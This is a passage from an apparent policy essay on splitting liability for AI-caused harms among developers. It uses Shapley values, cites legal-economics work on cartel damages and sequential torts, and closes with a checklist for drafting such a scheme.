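Now suppose the models are substitutes, so most attackers who couldn't get one would use the other, and together the firms create only $700 million of risk. A adds $600 million if counted first and $400 million if counted second, for an average of $500 million. B's average is $200 million, so A's share is 71.4%. If the risks instead add up to $900 million, A's share is 66.7%, the same as under a base with accurate risk weights. Shapley values are therefore worth calculating only if the firms' risks interact.

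Napel and Welter (2017), in *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages*, compare Shapley values with simpler ways to divide damages among companies that illegally fixed prices. EU law makes each company contribute according to its "relative responsibility", with turnover and market share as possible criteria. In their example of three companies, the Shapley shares of the harm from overcharging the third company's customers are 35.5%, 37.2% and 27.3%. Dividing the same harm in proportion to revenue gives 18.9%, 46% and 35.1%, so the first company would pay little more than half of its Shapley share.

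They tried several simple bases in simulated markets, and none was always closest to the Shapley shares. Market shares usually came closer than profits, but profits were the closest of the simple bases in one market. They also point out that profiting from harm isn't the same as causing it, which is a problem for any argument that AI developers should pay in proportion to revenue because they benefit from the technology.

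Shapley values can also divide responsibility when one firm builds on another's work. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) covers injuries that happen in sequence. The first wrongdoer pays for the damage it would have done alone plus half of what the second adds, since the second couldn't have added anything without the first. Suppose E distilled its model from D's, D's model caused $40 billion of damage, and E's model then caused another $60 billion. D would pay $70 billion and E would pay $30 billion.

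If E was more careless, the court could assign it two-thirds of the added damage instead of half, and E would pay $40 billion. Ferey and Dehez show that this matches the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Measuring a base and then applying risk weights follows a similar order.

The method is also useful when either of two developers' models could have caused all the damage alone. A court that asked whether the harm would have happened without developer A's model would have to clear A, because developer B's model would have been enough, and clear B for the same reason. The Shapley value assigns half the liability to each. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (2021) finds that Shapley shares give injurers the best incentives if they act simultaneously. AI developers often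 react to one another's releases, though, so this result may not apply to them.

A regulator's main difficulty would be estimating the risk from each possible group of firms as if the other firms didn't exist. Five firms can form 31 groups, and ten can form 1,023. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) notes that Shapley values can be impractical to compute in general, but a computer could easily handle ten developers. For their estimates, Napel and Welter can adapt the economic models that competition authorities use to predict the effects of mergers, but nobody has a tested model of how one AI developer changes the danger from another.

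They suggest a shortcut that might work here, in which the regulator judges only whether the harm from each group would have been large or small, instead of estimating an exact amount. For example, after an attack that combined two models, investigators might be able to say whether either model alone would have been enough. That makes Shapley values more practical for dividing a loss among a few firms whose roles are known than for setting the whole industry's shares each year.

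### A checklist for the drafter

This checklist is an inference from the problems described so far, not a summary of an existing model law.

1. Period. State which years count, how quickly old activity loses weight, and when the regulator fixes the shares. Define the date of the loss too, because an attack may begin in December and nobody may notice until March.
2. Scope. List the firms, activities and kinds of harm that the scheme covers, and specify which part of a loss the firms share. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how the American nuclear scheme does this. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest.
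3. Affiliates. Treat companies as one firm if ownership or control connects them, and make the whole group liable for its share. Include rules for joint ventures and for models that change hands.
4. Inherited compute. Set the fraction of a teacher's compute that counts toward a student, the proof required and a limit for students with several teachers.
5. Audit. Give auditors access to chip, sales and usage records, and specify the figure that applies if records are missing. Make the penalty for a false report larger than the expected gain from it. The evidence behind the risk weights needs auditing as well.
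6. Dispute procedure. Hear all challenges to a year's shares in one proceeding, because any reduction for one firm raises the others' bills. After a catastrophe, collect the published shares immediately and correct any errors later, with interest, so that victims don't have to wait for the firms to finish arguing.
7. Revision. Require a review of the base, the mixture and the risk weights at fixed intervals, and apply changes only to later losses. Trout recommends an expiry date for his fee scheme so that it doesn't outlast its usefulness. A liability scheme with an expiry date should still cover harm that appears later from models developed while it was in force.
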